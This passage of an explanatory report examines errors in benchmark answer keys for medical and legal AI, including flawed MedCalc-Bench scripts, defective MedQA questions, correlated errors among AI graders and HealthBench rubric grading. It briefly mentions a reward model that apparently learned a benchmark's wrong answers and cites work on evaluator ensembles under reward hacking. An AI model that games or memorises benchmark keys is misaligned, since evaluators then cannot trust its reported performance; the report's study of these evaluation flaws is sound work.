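It made answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely.

Suppose the anion gap question, with its wrong label, had been in the training set, and seven of the eight answers said the value could not be calculated while one gave −2.75. The average reward would be 0.2125. Relative to that average, each of the seven correct answers would score about −0.11 and the wrong one about +0.79, so the model would become less likely to say that information is missing. Because the old labels always contain a value, the copy trained on them could never get the larger reward by declining to answer.

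Before training, both copies answered 28% of the 50 physician-checked items correctly. Late in training, the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9% and the other copy averaged 38.4%, a gap of 13.5 points. The gap was smaller on the 887 items with new labels, 71.4% against 62.6%.

Neither comparison is quite neutral. The 50 items are those on which the old and new labels conflicted most, so the choice of label matters more there than elsewhere. The sample is also small, and the paper's narrow confidence interval for the gap (10.6 to 16.6 points) seems to reflect variation between saved versions of the two models, not the uncertainty from testing so few cases. The larger set avoids that selection, but Gemini wrote most of the labels used for grading there as well as those used for training, so a copy that had merely picked up Gemini's habits would score higher. Gemini had no part in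 the answer key to MedQA, the examination benchmark, where the copy trained on new labels was ahead by only 0.2 to 1.0 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on faulty labels worsens a model's performance on the task they belong to, but much weaker evidence that it damages the model's general medical knowledge.

The copy trained on the old labels still improved by about ten points, even on the most contested items. This fits the earlier finding that scattered errors, like GPT-4's confusion of haemoglobin with albumin, tend to average out. An error in a script is more harmful because the script repeats it for every patient it applies to, and the model can learn it as if it were the rule.

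### Typing errors in the calculators

*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) compared the scripts for all 55 calculators with the original medical publications, guidelines or MDCalc's documentation and found more than 20 mistakes. One script had "liver_diease" instead of "liver_disease", so patients with liver disease received no points for it. Another gave the molecular weight of bilirubin as 548.66 instead of 584.66. The script for opioid doses multiplied fentanyl patch doses by 0.13, but the CDC's 2022 guideline uses 2.4. Several of the mistakes, though not all, changed a reference answer.

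MedCalc-Bench has published corrections since November 2025, including a release called MedCalc-Bench Verified, but problems remained in that release. In an audit, Krohn-Grimberghe gave GPT-5.2 the 198 questions from it that a weaker model had got wrong, and GPT-5.2 matched the key on 140. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 29 of the 58 remaining failures to the model, 19 to the key or the scoring, and 10 to questions too ambiguous to settle. Half of these failures may therefore not have been the model's fault. This split should be treated with caution, however, because it relied partly on GPT-5.2's assessment of its own answers.

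Even when the answer key is correct, a question can test little medical skill. When Krohn-Grimberghe added the formula to each question, the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. Most of its earlier errors apparently came from not remembering formulas, which doctors look up.

Other researchers have begun to take the audits into account. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (October 2026) cites them as the reason for using the corrected release and keeping to one version throughout. Ye and colleagues estimate that one of the new releases replaced about 70% of the original test items and annotations, so scores on different versions can't be compared.

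### Examination questions that lost their pictures

Some MedQA questions lost essential material when the dataset's compilers collected them from public websites in 2020. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, had OpenAI's o1 answer all 1,273 test questions. Its answer differed from the key on 63 of them, and the researchers looked these up in the original question banks. Fourteen lacked a figure needed to answer them, such as a scan showing scarred lungs. Another twelve were ambiguous, and the question banks' editors had since rewritten them. Altogether, 26 of the 63 apparent mistakes (41%) involved a defective question.

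One of the ambiguous questions describes a three-month-old with a heart murmur who has trouble feeding. The key gives a missing piece of chromosome 22 as the cause, but the options also include the mother's drinking during pregnancy. The editors later added that the baby's muscles go into spasm during a blood pressure reading, which is a sign of the chromosome defect, but MedQA still has the old wording.

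The 26 defective questions make up 2% of the test. This is a minimum, since Liu, Liu and Wright did not examine the 1,210 questions on which o1 matched the key. In an earlier, broader review in 2024, Google researchers developing medical versions of Gemini had US physicians relabel the MedQA test. The physicians judged 7.4% of the questions, or about 94, unfit for evaluation because of missing information, a wrong answer or more than one plausible reading. Since o1's answers differed from the key on only 63 questions, they must have matched it on at least 31 that the physicians rejected.

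A model can match the key on a defective question by luck, by picking up clues in the wording, or because it saw the question and its answer during training. Models seldom point out the defect, whereas a doctor would ask to see a missing scan. Neither o1 nor the smaller o3-mini pointed out a missing figure or an ambiguity in any of the 26 questions, and GPT-5.2 Pro did so in six. The June 2026 comparison used 500 MedQA questions. At a rate of 7.4%, about 37 of them would be unfit, which is more than the three questions that separated Claude from OpenEvidence.

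### Labels that software took from X-ray reports

Software, rather than doctors, assigned the labels in several of the largest public collections of chest X-rays. It extracted disease names from radiologists' written reports, and such software often misreads negation. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report that concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". The software labelled the image as pneumonia. Uncertain phrases such as "cannot exclude effusion" also cause problems, and the compilers of one collection often reduced them to a plain yes or no.

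Rafferty and Rajan had two board-certified radiologists review a sample of labels from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, two collections that together hold about 600,000 images. The radiologists disagreed with a substantial share of the labels. They judged each existing label instead of reading the image without seeing the label. People tend to accept an answer they have already seen, so the review may have understated the error rate. But radiologists also disagree with one another, so some of the rejected labels may be defensible.

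Researchers often test X-ray models only against labels from the same kind of software that labeled the training data. A model that has learned to label X-rays as showing pneumonia when their reports merely mention it would do well on such a test, because the test labels contain the same error.

### A legal key made by comparing two answers

Large Legal Fictions, a 2024 dataset by Dahl and colleagues, includes a task in which models state the central holding of a US court case (the point of law that the court decided). The labels record whether each answer is a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or invented. The researchers produced the labels by comparing two language model outputs instead of reading the judgment.

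Comparing two accounts of a holding takes little effort and can reveal errors, since at least one account must be false if they contradict each other. But the comparison does not show which one is false, so a correct answer can be labeled "hallucinated" because the other account was wrong. Two accounts can also contain the same mistake, in which case both pass.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) took 300 of these answers for LePhantomCite, their test of citation checkers. They checked every entry by hand in Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and corrected the labels where necessary. They found that 42 of the 300 answers were not hallucinations. Some of the 42 may have been labelled correctly from the start, so this figure does not give an error rate for the old labels.

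One recheck of 300 answers about US cases is weak evidence about legal answer keys in general. It gives no error rate for bar examination questions, contracts or statutes, or for other countries. Ye and colleagues suggest that their three-round design would also suit legal reasoning, but the blind round would be harder there. A second model can recalculate a medical score from the note and a published formula, but to recompute a legal answer it would have to find a legal authority and check whether it supports the claim. Law also has no equivalent of the 5% margin that a program uses to decide whether two answers conflict.

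### Finding suspicious labels with many models

Experts can't recheck every answer in every key, so researchers look for ways to pick out the suspicious ones first. The simplest is to give the test to several models and flag each question where most of their answers differ from the key. If the models' errors are independent, most of the models are unlikely to get the same question wrong when the key is correct.

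Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, tried this with ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. The method flagged 1,140 questions. An automated checker with web search then examined 998 of them. It confirmed 238 label errors (23.8%), classified 653 flags (65.4%) as false alarms, and put the rest in neither category. If the checker was right, replacing every flagged label with the majority's answer would have removed 238 wrong labels but made 653 correct ones wrong.

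Item response theory, a statistical method from human testing, also takes into account which models reject the key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use it to describe the probability P that a model's answer matches the key:

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, which the method estimates from its answers to all the questions, and b is this question's difficulty. The number a sets how sharply the question separates able models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A very weak model matches the key with probability c, often by guessing, and a very strong one with probability d.

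For a sound question, d should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, the pattern reverses. Strong models find the correct answer and lose the mark, while weak ones guess and sometimes hit the answer in the key. On a question with two options, P might fall from about 0.5 for the weakest models to almost 0 for the strongest. Land and Bikel therefore fit the curve to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and compare the results:

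Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

The term ℓ measures how well a curve fits the models' answers. If Δℓ is positive, the falling curve fits better, so the label is suspect.

The method flagged 874 of about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks, based on the answers of 114 models. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science and choices between AI-written replies. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a faulty label or were too subjective for a single answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, leaving aside subjective ones, 95% were mislabelled.

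Most of the benefit seems to come from using strong models. When Land and Bikel ranked questions only by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the answer key, 78.6% of the top 874 were faulty or subjective, almost as many as with the full method. Berriche and colleagues had far more false alarms, perhaps because their ten models included several small ones, or because answers about security threats change when the official databases change. Neither team tested a medical or legal benchmark, so it is unclear which result would hold in those fields.

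Land and Bikel's figures also depend on another AI judgment. GPT-5.4 decided which labels were faulty after weighing the opinions of several strong models, so the 81% partly measures whether one group of strong models agrees with another. About 18,300 questions went unflagged, and 3% of those is roughly 550 faulty or subjective questions, compared with about 710 among the flagged. By that estimate, the method missed about two in five of the faulty or subjective questions.

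Once auditors know which labels are wrong, they can use them to look for models that were exposed to the answer key before testing. Land and Bikel examined several reward models, which developers use to score answers during training. On mislabelled questions that asked for the best of several replies, one model chose the key's wrong answer 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have contained the questions, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Auditors could run the same comparison on MedQA, using the questions that are missing their pictures.

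### Errors that every model shares

These methods can catch an error only if some model's answer differs from the key. Suppose a 1979 test had asked how to treat a peptic ulcer and its reference answer was milk. Models trained on the textbooks of the time would have matched the key, and the strongest would have done so most reliably because they had learned the textbooks best. Counting disagreements would not have flagged the question. It would even have looked like a good question under item response theory, since the probability of matching the key rises with ability.

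Before their analysis, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 questions on which all the answer-writing models gave the same answer, because such questions don't show differences in ability. In most cases that answer matched the key. Most of these matches are presumably easy questions with correct labels, but a mistake that every model had learned would have been removed with them.

The same weakness can make a correct label look wrong. If an editor updated an answer key after *Trump v. Slaughter*, models trained before the ruling would still apply *Humphrey's Executor* to the FTC, and those most accurate on the old case would do so most consistently. Both methods would then flag the updated label as an error, and an editor who trusted the flag would change the key back to the old law.

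Checking a key against its sources avoids this problem. Krohn-Grimberghe's comparison of scripts with medical publications can find a wrong coefficient even if every model has memorised the same one, although it can't find a mistake in the publication itself. To estimate how many errors remain, experts would also have to answer a random sample of questions from the whole key, including those on which every model agrees with it, without seeing the key's answers. If they found no errors in a sample of 300, the true error rate would probably be below 1%, provided the experts had not learned the same mistakes.

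## What does a faulty answer key do to a score?

How much a faulty key distorts a total score depends on how many of its answers are wrong and on whether the model makes the same mistakes.

### Errors that the model does not share

Consider a test of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a drug is safe in pregnancy or whether a judgment is still good law. Let a be the probability that the model is right and e the probability that the key is wrong. The model's answer matches the key if both are right. It also matches if both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. If the errors are independent, the model is no more likely to be wrong where the key is wrong than elsewhere, and its measured accuracy m is

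m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If a model's true accuracy a is 0.95 and the key's error rate e is 0.07, the measured score m is 0.07 + 0.95 × 0.86, or about 0.887. A perfect model would score 0.93, because it would lose a mark on every question that the key gets wrong. The 5-point gap in accuracy between the two models therefore shrinks to 4.3 points in their scores. Independent errors in the key lower good scores and bring them closer together but, apart from chance, don't change the ranking. The result is similar for multiple-choice questions. With four options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the first model would score 0.885.

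Solving the formula for a recovers the true accuracy from the score:

a = (m − e) / (1 − 2e)

The value of e must come from outside the test. For medical tests, *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* lists earlier validation studies, experiments and field studies as sources. For an answer key, experts can recheck a random sample of questions to estimate e. Any error in e also makes the estimate of true accuracy wrong. If m is 0.887, an e of 0.05 gives a true accuracy of 93%, and an e of 0.09 gives 97%.

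When one of the two possible answers is rare, errors in the reference can distort a score more than their overall rate suggests. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* gives an example with 1,000 cases, of which 100 are truly positive. The reference is right for 90% of the positive cases and 90% of the negative ones, and the classifier under test is right for 80% of each. Its measured accuracy is 74% instead of 80%. But the reference labels 90 negative cases as positive, as many as the positive cases it labels correctly. The classifier correctly rejects most of those 90, and each rejection counts as a miss, so it appears to find only 50% of the positive cases when it finds 80%.

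### Errors that the model repeats

A model that has learned every mistake in the key and gets another 3% of the questions wrong loses marks only for that 3%.

| Model | Truly right (%) | Score with a key that is 7% wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 93 |
| Errs on 5% of questions, independently of the key | 95 | 88.7 |
| Repeats all the key's errors and errs on another 3% | 90 | 97 |

The least accurate model comes first. If s is the share of questions on which model and key are both wrong, the general formula for yes-or-no questions is

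m = a − e + 2s

If two models are equally accurate, the one that shares more of the key's errors scores higher, by two points for each extra percentage point of shared error (s). It gains one point by matching the key's wrong answers and another because, with accuracy fixed, it makes fewer mistakes on questions the key gets right. Without knowing s, a researcher can say only that a model's true accuracy is within e, the key's error rate, of its score. A model that scores 97% with this key could be right anywhere from 90% to 100% of the time. A model that leads another by almost 14 points (2e) could in principle be the less accurate of the two.

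Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, relate the overlap to the correlation ρ between two sets of errors. In the notation used here,

s = (1 − a)e + ρ√(a(1 − a)e(1 − e))

When pairs of AI models judged the same false claims, their written verdicts had an average correlation of about 0.25. If the model that is right 95% of the time were correlated with the key to the same degree, it would score 91.5% instead of 88.7%. The 0.25 figure comes from pairs of models, so it is most relevant to keys that models helped to write, such as the one for MedCalc-Bench.

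Researchers who evaluate laboratory tests have long known about this effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the reference test detects half of the patients who have the disease and a new test detects 80%. If the new test tends to miss the same patients as the reference, with a correlation of 0.4, it appears to detect 96%. A faulty reference often does little harm to a comparison between two new tests because it affects both. In simulations, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found strong bias in the difference between two tests only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's and the other's did not. The second and third models in the table differ in this way.

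On a benchmark for sorting scanned documents, a model seems to have earned credit for reproducing wrong labels. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 documents and judged about 10.5% of the labels wrong, yet the best published model scores 98.8%. If the test questions have the same error rate as the whole collection, that model must have reproduced nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels. One likely reason is that 35.2% of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, which may carry the same wrong label. Some of the labels judged wrong may instead reflect different definitions, because the original compilers never published criteria for their categories and Larson and Leach had to write them.

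Medical and legal answer keys can easily share errors with the models they are used to grade, because the people who write the keys consult much of the same literature that developers use to train models. For example, if a key predates *Trump v. Slaughter*, a model gains a mark for an answer that overlooks the ruling and loses one for an answer that applies it. A second benchmark may not help, since Land and Bikel found that errors in older keys reappear unchanged in benchmarks derived from them.

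A model and an expert can also make the same error because they rely on the same evidence. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a 2026 review, discusses models that detect inflammation around the root of a tooth. Researchers often compare the model's reading of an X-ray with a dentist's. If the inflammation does not show on the X-ray, both will miss it and the model will be marked correct. The comparison is fair if the claim is only that the model detects what dentists can see on X-rays. To test whether it detects the disease, researchers need a reference from another source, such as a three-dimensional scan, although such scans also miss about one case in ten.

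### Rechecking only the disagreements

A common shortcut is to recheck only the questions on which the model and the key differ. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) did this for GPT-4o and found that 13 of its 31 apparent mistakes were the human labellers' mistakes. Counting those 13 as correct would put GPT-4o's accuracy at 91%, but the paper calls that conclusion premature, because the labellers may also have been wrong where the model agreed with them.

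For the second model in the table, the shortcut raises the score from 88.7% to 95.4%, close to the true 95%. The third model keeps its 97%, since every disagreement is its own mistake. Specialists in medical testing call this practice discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* describes the problems with the practice. According to The Gray Sheet's *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff*, the draft guidance had called discrepant resolution inadequate by itself for judging a new test against an imperfect standard.

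### What a majority vote adds

Another common remedy is to ask several reviewers and take the majority answer as the key. Suppose three reviewers are each right 80% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and always err together, the majority is also right 80% of the time, so voting adds nothing. Voting can even lower accuracy. Suppose two reviewers are wrong on 30% of the questions and nobody is wrong on the rest. Each reviewer can still be right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 70% of the time.

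Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much AI reviewers overlap. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority opinion of 100 people. A standard formula converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

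The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges at that correlation could not raise the total above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, while independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

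Some of this shared error may reflect differences in interpretation, since the reference answers were a crowd's opinions and the models tended to label items as contradictions where people did not. But ambiguity can't explain most of it, because the effective number of votes rose only to 2.7 on items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed.

Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In an extreme case reported in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The paper also found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. The models in both studies are now old,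 but given that trend, there is little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

### Inferring the truth and the reviewers' accuracy together

A majority vote gives a careless reviewer as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for patient records that estimates each reviewer's error rates even when nobody knows the true answers. It starts from a provisional set of answers, such as the majority verdicts, and measures each reviewer against them. It then recalculates the probability of each answer, giving accurate reviewers more weight, and repeats the two steps until the numbers settle. For three reviewers with verdicts y₁, y₂ and y₃, the probability that the true answer is k is proportional to

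π(k) × C₁(k, y₁) × C₂(k, y₂) × C₃(k, y₃)

where π(k) is how common answer k is overall and Cⱼ(k, y) is the probability that reviewer j gives verdict y when the truth is k. For example, suppose yes and no are equally common, Anna is right 95% of the time, and Ben and Carla are each right 70% of the time. Anna says yes and the others say no. The odds in favour of yes are (0.95/0.05) × (0.3/0.7) × (0.3/0.7), or about 3.5 to 1, so the method sides with Anna against the majority.

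Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the reviewers' errors are independent given the true answer. Suppose Ben and Carla trained with the same textbook and always give the same verdict. They form the majority on every question, so the first step rates both as 100% accurate. Anna agrees with them only 68% of the time (0.3 + 0.95 × 0.4, by the formula for a faulty key), so the method rates the best reviewer as the worst. Repeating the steps doesn't help, because Ben and Carla's perfect agreement keeps their ratings at 100%. The original fitting procedure often produces estimates of exactly 0% or 100%, according to *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, and they occur even in Dawid and Skene's own paper.

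The method can also go wrong when only some reviewers share mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with three AI reviewers, two of which share mistakes. A procedure that assumes the reviewers err independently picks the wrong label, even when given each reviewer's true accuracy. In Kohli's main test, the Dawid–Skene method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a plain majority vote, but it did slightly better than the vote on another dataset.

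### Two tests in two populations

Two sources of answers are too few for a majority vote, but Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that they can be enough to estimate each source's error rates if researchers apply both to two populations. Their example compares the Mantoux and Tine skin tests for tuberculosis.

| Result | School district (555 people) | Sanatorium (1,322 people) |
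|---|---:|---:|
| Both tests positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both tests negative | 528 | 367 |

The six unknowns are the share of people with tuberculosis in each population and each test's false positive and false negative rates. There are also six equations, because each of the two columns supplies three independent proportions, and the fourth follows from the total. Solving them gives a tuberculosis rate of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. By this estimate, the Mantoux test misses 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. The equations also have a second solution in which "sick" and "healthy" are swapped, which researchers rule out by assuming that the tests do better than chance.

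The estimates agreed well with a direct check. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%. But the check isn't fully independent, because the sanatorium data came from the same earlier study as these patients.

The method assumes that the disease is more common in one population than in the other, that each test has the same error rates in both, and that the tests' errors are independent. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains that independence here means that, once a patient's true status is known, the result of one test gives no clue to the result of the other. Hui and Walter considered this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example is less convincing by that standard, since both tests look for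 a skin reaction. In a similar case, *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* did not treat two antibody tests as independent because both measure the same biological process.

For AI advice, the two "tests" could be a model and a clinician who each judge whether patients need urgent care, in an emergency department and in a general practice. Each would need to have the same error rates in both places, which is doubtful if one has harder cases. A legal version could use two tools that check whether judgments are still good law, but if both rely on the same citator, both will repeat its labelling errors. If the tools make all the same mistakes, they never disagree, and the method gives an estimated error rate of zero for both.

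### Correcting a score with a small, careful sample

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, AI judges' scores and disagreements can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Researchers therefore need a check from outside the judges. The simplest is to have experts carefully check a small random sample of the model's answers against the evidence or the law, and settle any disagreements among themselves.

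For each answer in the sample, the experts record whether it is correct and whether the key, or an AI grader, marked it as correct. Let q₁ be the share of correct answers that received a mark and q₀ the share of wrong answers that did not. If p is the share of all answers that received a mark, the true share of correct answers, θ, follows from

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

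*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out this correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The first formula in this section is the special case where q₁ and q₀ both equal 1 − e. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the correction with an AI grader that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. With this grader, a model that is right half the time would score 60%, and one that is right 95% of the time would score 87%.

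The correction works even for a model that shares the key's errors, provided the experts measure q₁ and q₀ on that model's own answers. The third model in the table is right only where the key is right, so q₁ is 1. Ten in every hundred of its answers are wrong, and the key marks only three of those ten as wrong, so q₀ is 0.3. With p = 0.97, the formula gives the true value of 90%. Using the second model's rates, both 0.93, would give an impossible 105%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of rates for several models, especially when the denominator q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small.

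A small denominator also makes the result sensitive to chance. A sample of 100 answers from the third model would contain only about ten wrong ones. If the key had marked two of those ten as wrong instead of three, the corrected accuracy would be 85%, and with four it would be 92.5%. A useful sample therefore needs enough wrong answers. The experts also must not have learned the mistakes that appear in the key.

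### Scoring by how certain the experts were

The methods so far are meant to find one correct answer per question. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, propose grouping the questions by how strongly experts agreed and reporting a score for each group. If three of five doctors chose the majority label, another doctor with the same training will presumably choose it about 60% of the time. On 100 such questions, that doctor's chance of matching the label at least 80 times is about 0.002%. The doctor would match about 60 times and a coin toss about 50, so scores on these questions hardly distinguish an expert from someone guessing.

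The idea was tested on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert. Unlike the collection's software-labelled images, these had labels from five radiologists. Three other radiologists had also read them for comparison. The results below are for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Reference radiologists who chose the majority label | X-rays | Accuracy of the other radiologists (%) | Accuracy of Gemini 3 (%) |
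|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67 | 62 |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90 | 77 |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98 | 72 |
| All | 500 | 93 | 72 |

The gap between the model and the radiologists grew from 5 points where the radiologists were split to 26 where they were unanimous. GPT-5.1 had the same 26-point gap. A test of mostly borderline images would have made both models look almost as good as radiologists. Elangovan and colleagues found an even larger contrast for enlarged hearts, but only about six of the X-rays in the unanimous group showed one, so that result is tentative. Both models are about a year old, and current ones may do better.

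The method treats the majority label as correct. The 1979 question about ulcers and milk would have been in the group with the highest certainty, and a model that repeated the doctors' error would have received full marks. In a legal version, the experts would have to vote on what the law now is, not on whether the judges decided well.

### Comparing a model with the spread of expert opinion

In *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025) had seven physicians read 360 dialogues between a patient and a doctor and list three possible diagnoses for each. Eight AI models did the same. The researchers then tested whether each model agreed with the physicians as much as the physicians agreed with one another, instead of scoring it against a majority label.

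They use two measures. Relative Recall of Algorithmic Diagnostics (RRAD) starts from R, the share of dialogues in which two lists have at least one diagnosis in common. Relative Precision of Algorithmic Diagnostics (RPAD) instead uses P, the share of all possible pairings between the two lists that match. In its strictest form, each measure is a ratio of averages:

RRAD = average R between model and physicians / average R between physicians

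RPAD = average P between model and physicians / average P between physicians

A value above 1 means the model agrees with the physicians more than they agree with each other. A "hardness" setting makes the test more lenient. At the most lenient setting, the model's highest agreement with any physician is divided by the lowest agreement between two physicians, so the model passes if it agrees with one physician at least as much as the two who agree least agree with each other.

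DeepSeek-V3 had the highest strict scores, with an RPAD of 1.15 for the first diagnosis and an RRAD of 1.16 for all three diagnoses. Six of the eight models had an RRAD above 1. A program checked whether two differently worded diagnoses meant the same thing, and it agreed with experts on 98% of test pairs. But one published example of a match pairs pelvic inflammatory disease with interstitial cystitis, which is a different condition.

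Such measures are meant to address the variation among physicians, which was so large that a model's ordinary score could change severalfold depending on which one served as the reference. Comparing the model with all seven removes that dependence. But a model can agree closely with experts and still be wrong. Suppose each physician independently gives the most common diagnosis in 60% of cases and a diagnosis nobody else gives in the rest. Two physicians then agree in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6). A model that always gives the most common diagnosis agrees with each physician in 60% of cases, so the ratio of its agreement with physicians to their agreement with each other is 1.67. The ratio would be the same even if the most common diagnosis were wrong every time.

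Kopanichuk and colleagues had the data to test how much this matters. In 180 dialogues, half of the total, the person playing the patient followed a script for a known disease. Checking the models' diagnoses against the scripted disease would show whether the models whose diagnoses were closest to the physicians' were also right most often.

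## How well do expert panels and rubrics judge answers?

In most large tests of free-text advice, an AI grader applies rubrics written by experts, because companies release new models faster than expert panels can read their output.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released the best-known medical test of this kind, HealthBench, in May 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* describes 5,000 conversations, some generated by AI and some by people trying to make models fail. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, and the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria.

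Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and an AI grader, originally GPT-4.1, judges whether the answer meets it. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the most an answer could earn. Suppose a parent asks about a two-month-old with a fever. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the parent to seek care the same day, 5 for asking how they took the temperature, and −8 for suggesting aspirin. An answer that meets only the first criterion scores 10 out of 15, or 67%.

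OpenAI tested the grader, GPT-4.1, by comparing its verdicts with physicians' verdicts. The physicians agreed with one another between 55% and 75% of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them at about the same rate. Its macro F1, a measure that weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally and is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.709. Physicians compared with each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme. A grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44.

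Matching the physicians' level of agreement would show only that an AI grader is about as reliable as a single physician. Suppose every criterion has a correct verdict and two physicians each reach it 85% of the time, independently. They will agree on 74.5% of verdicts (0.85² + 0.15²). An AI grader that is also right 85% of the time will agree with each of them equally often, provided it does not share their errors.

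Scores also depend heavily on which criteria are counted. In OpenAI's published results for its GPT-5 generation, GPT-4o scored 32.0% on the full test and the strongest GPT-5 model scored 67.2%. On the criteria that at least two physicians had validated, the same models scored 88.7% and 95.7%. Those criteria probably cover basic points that most models get right, but most of the gap between the two models came from the other criteria.

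### HealthBench Professional

The successor, *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, April 2026), covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, namely consultations about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations, and three or more physicians drafted and revised each rubric. OpenAI chose the final 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates and favored those that were difficult for its own recent models. These tasks are about 3.5 times as common in the final set as in the original pool. In about a third of the tasks, physicians were trying to make the model fail.

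OpenAI also had physicians in the relevant specialty write answers, with web access and no time limit. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores at launch.

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
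| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

These systems are no longer the newest. WizWand, a website that tracks benchmark results, now ranks the score of 59 seventh in one list and eleventh in another.

The physicians' score of 43.7 does not mean that more than half of their advice was wrong, because a doctor who gives safe, brief advice loses points for leaving out anything else the rubric's writers wanted. OpenAI's models may also be better tuned to those writers' preferences. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* explains that physicians review example answers and describe ideal behaviour, and that the company uses this work both to measure its models and to improve them. The grader is GPT-5.4, the model inside the winning product, according to OpenMFM's slide review *HealthBench Professional* (2026).

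### Why physicians split over the same answer

OpenAI published the individual verdicts behind its check of the original HealthBench grader. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) uses them to investigate why the physicians disagreed. The data contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one answer paired with one criterion, such as whether a particular reply about chest pain tells the patient to call an ambulance. Nearly all cases had exactly two reviewers, and the reviewers split on 22.5% of cases. Physicians judged the criterion "met" 77% of the time. If they had answered at random at that rate, they would have split on about 35% of cases. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore only about 0.36.

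The researchers fitted a model that treats each verdict (1 for met, 0 for not met) as a sum:

verdict = overall average + physician + criterion + remainder

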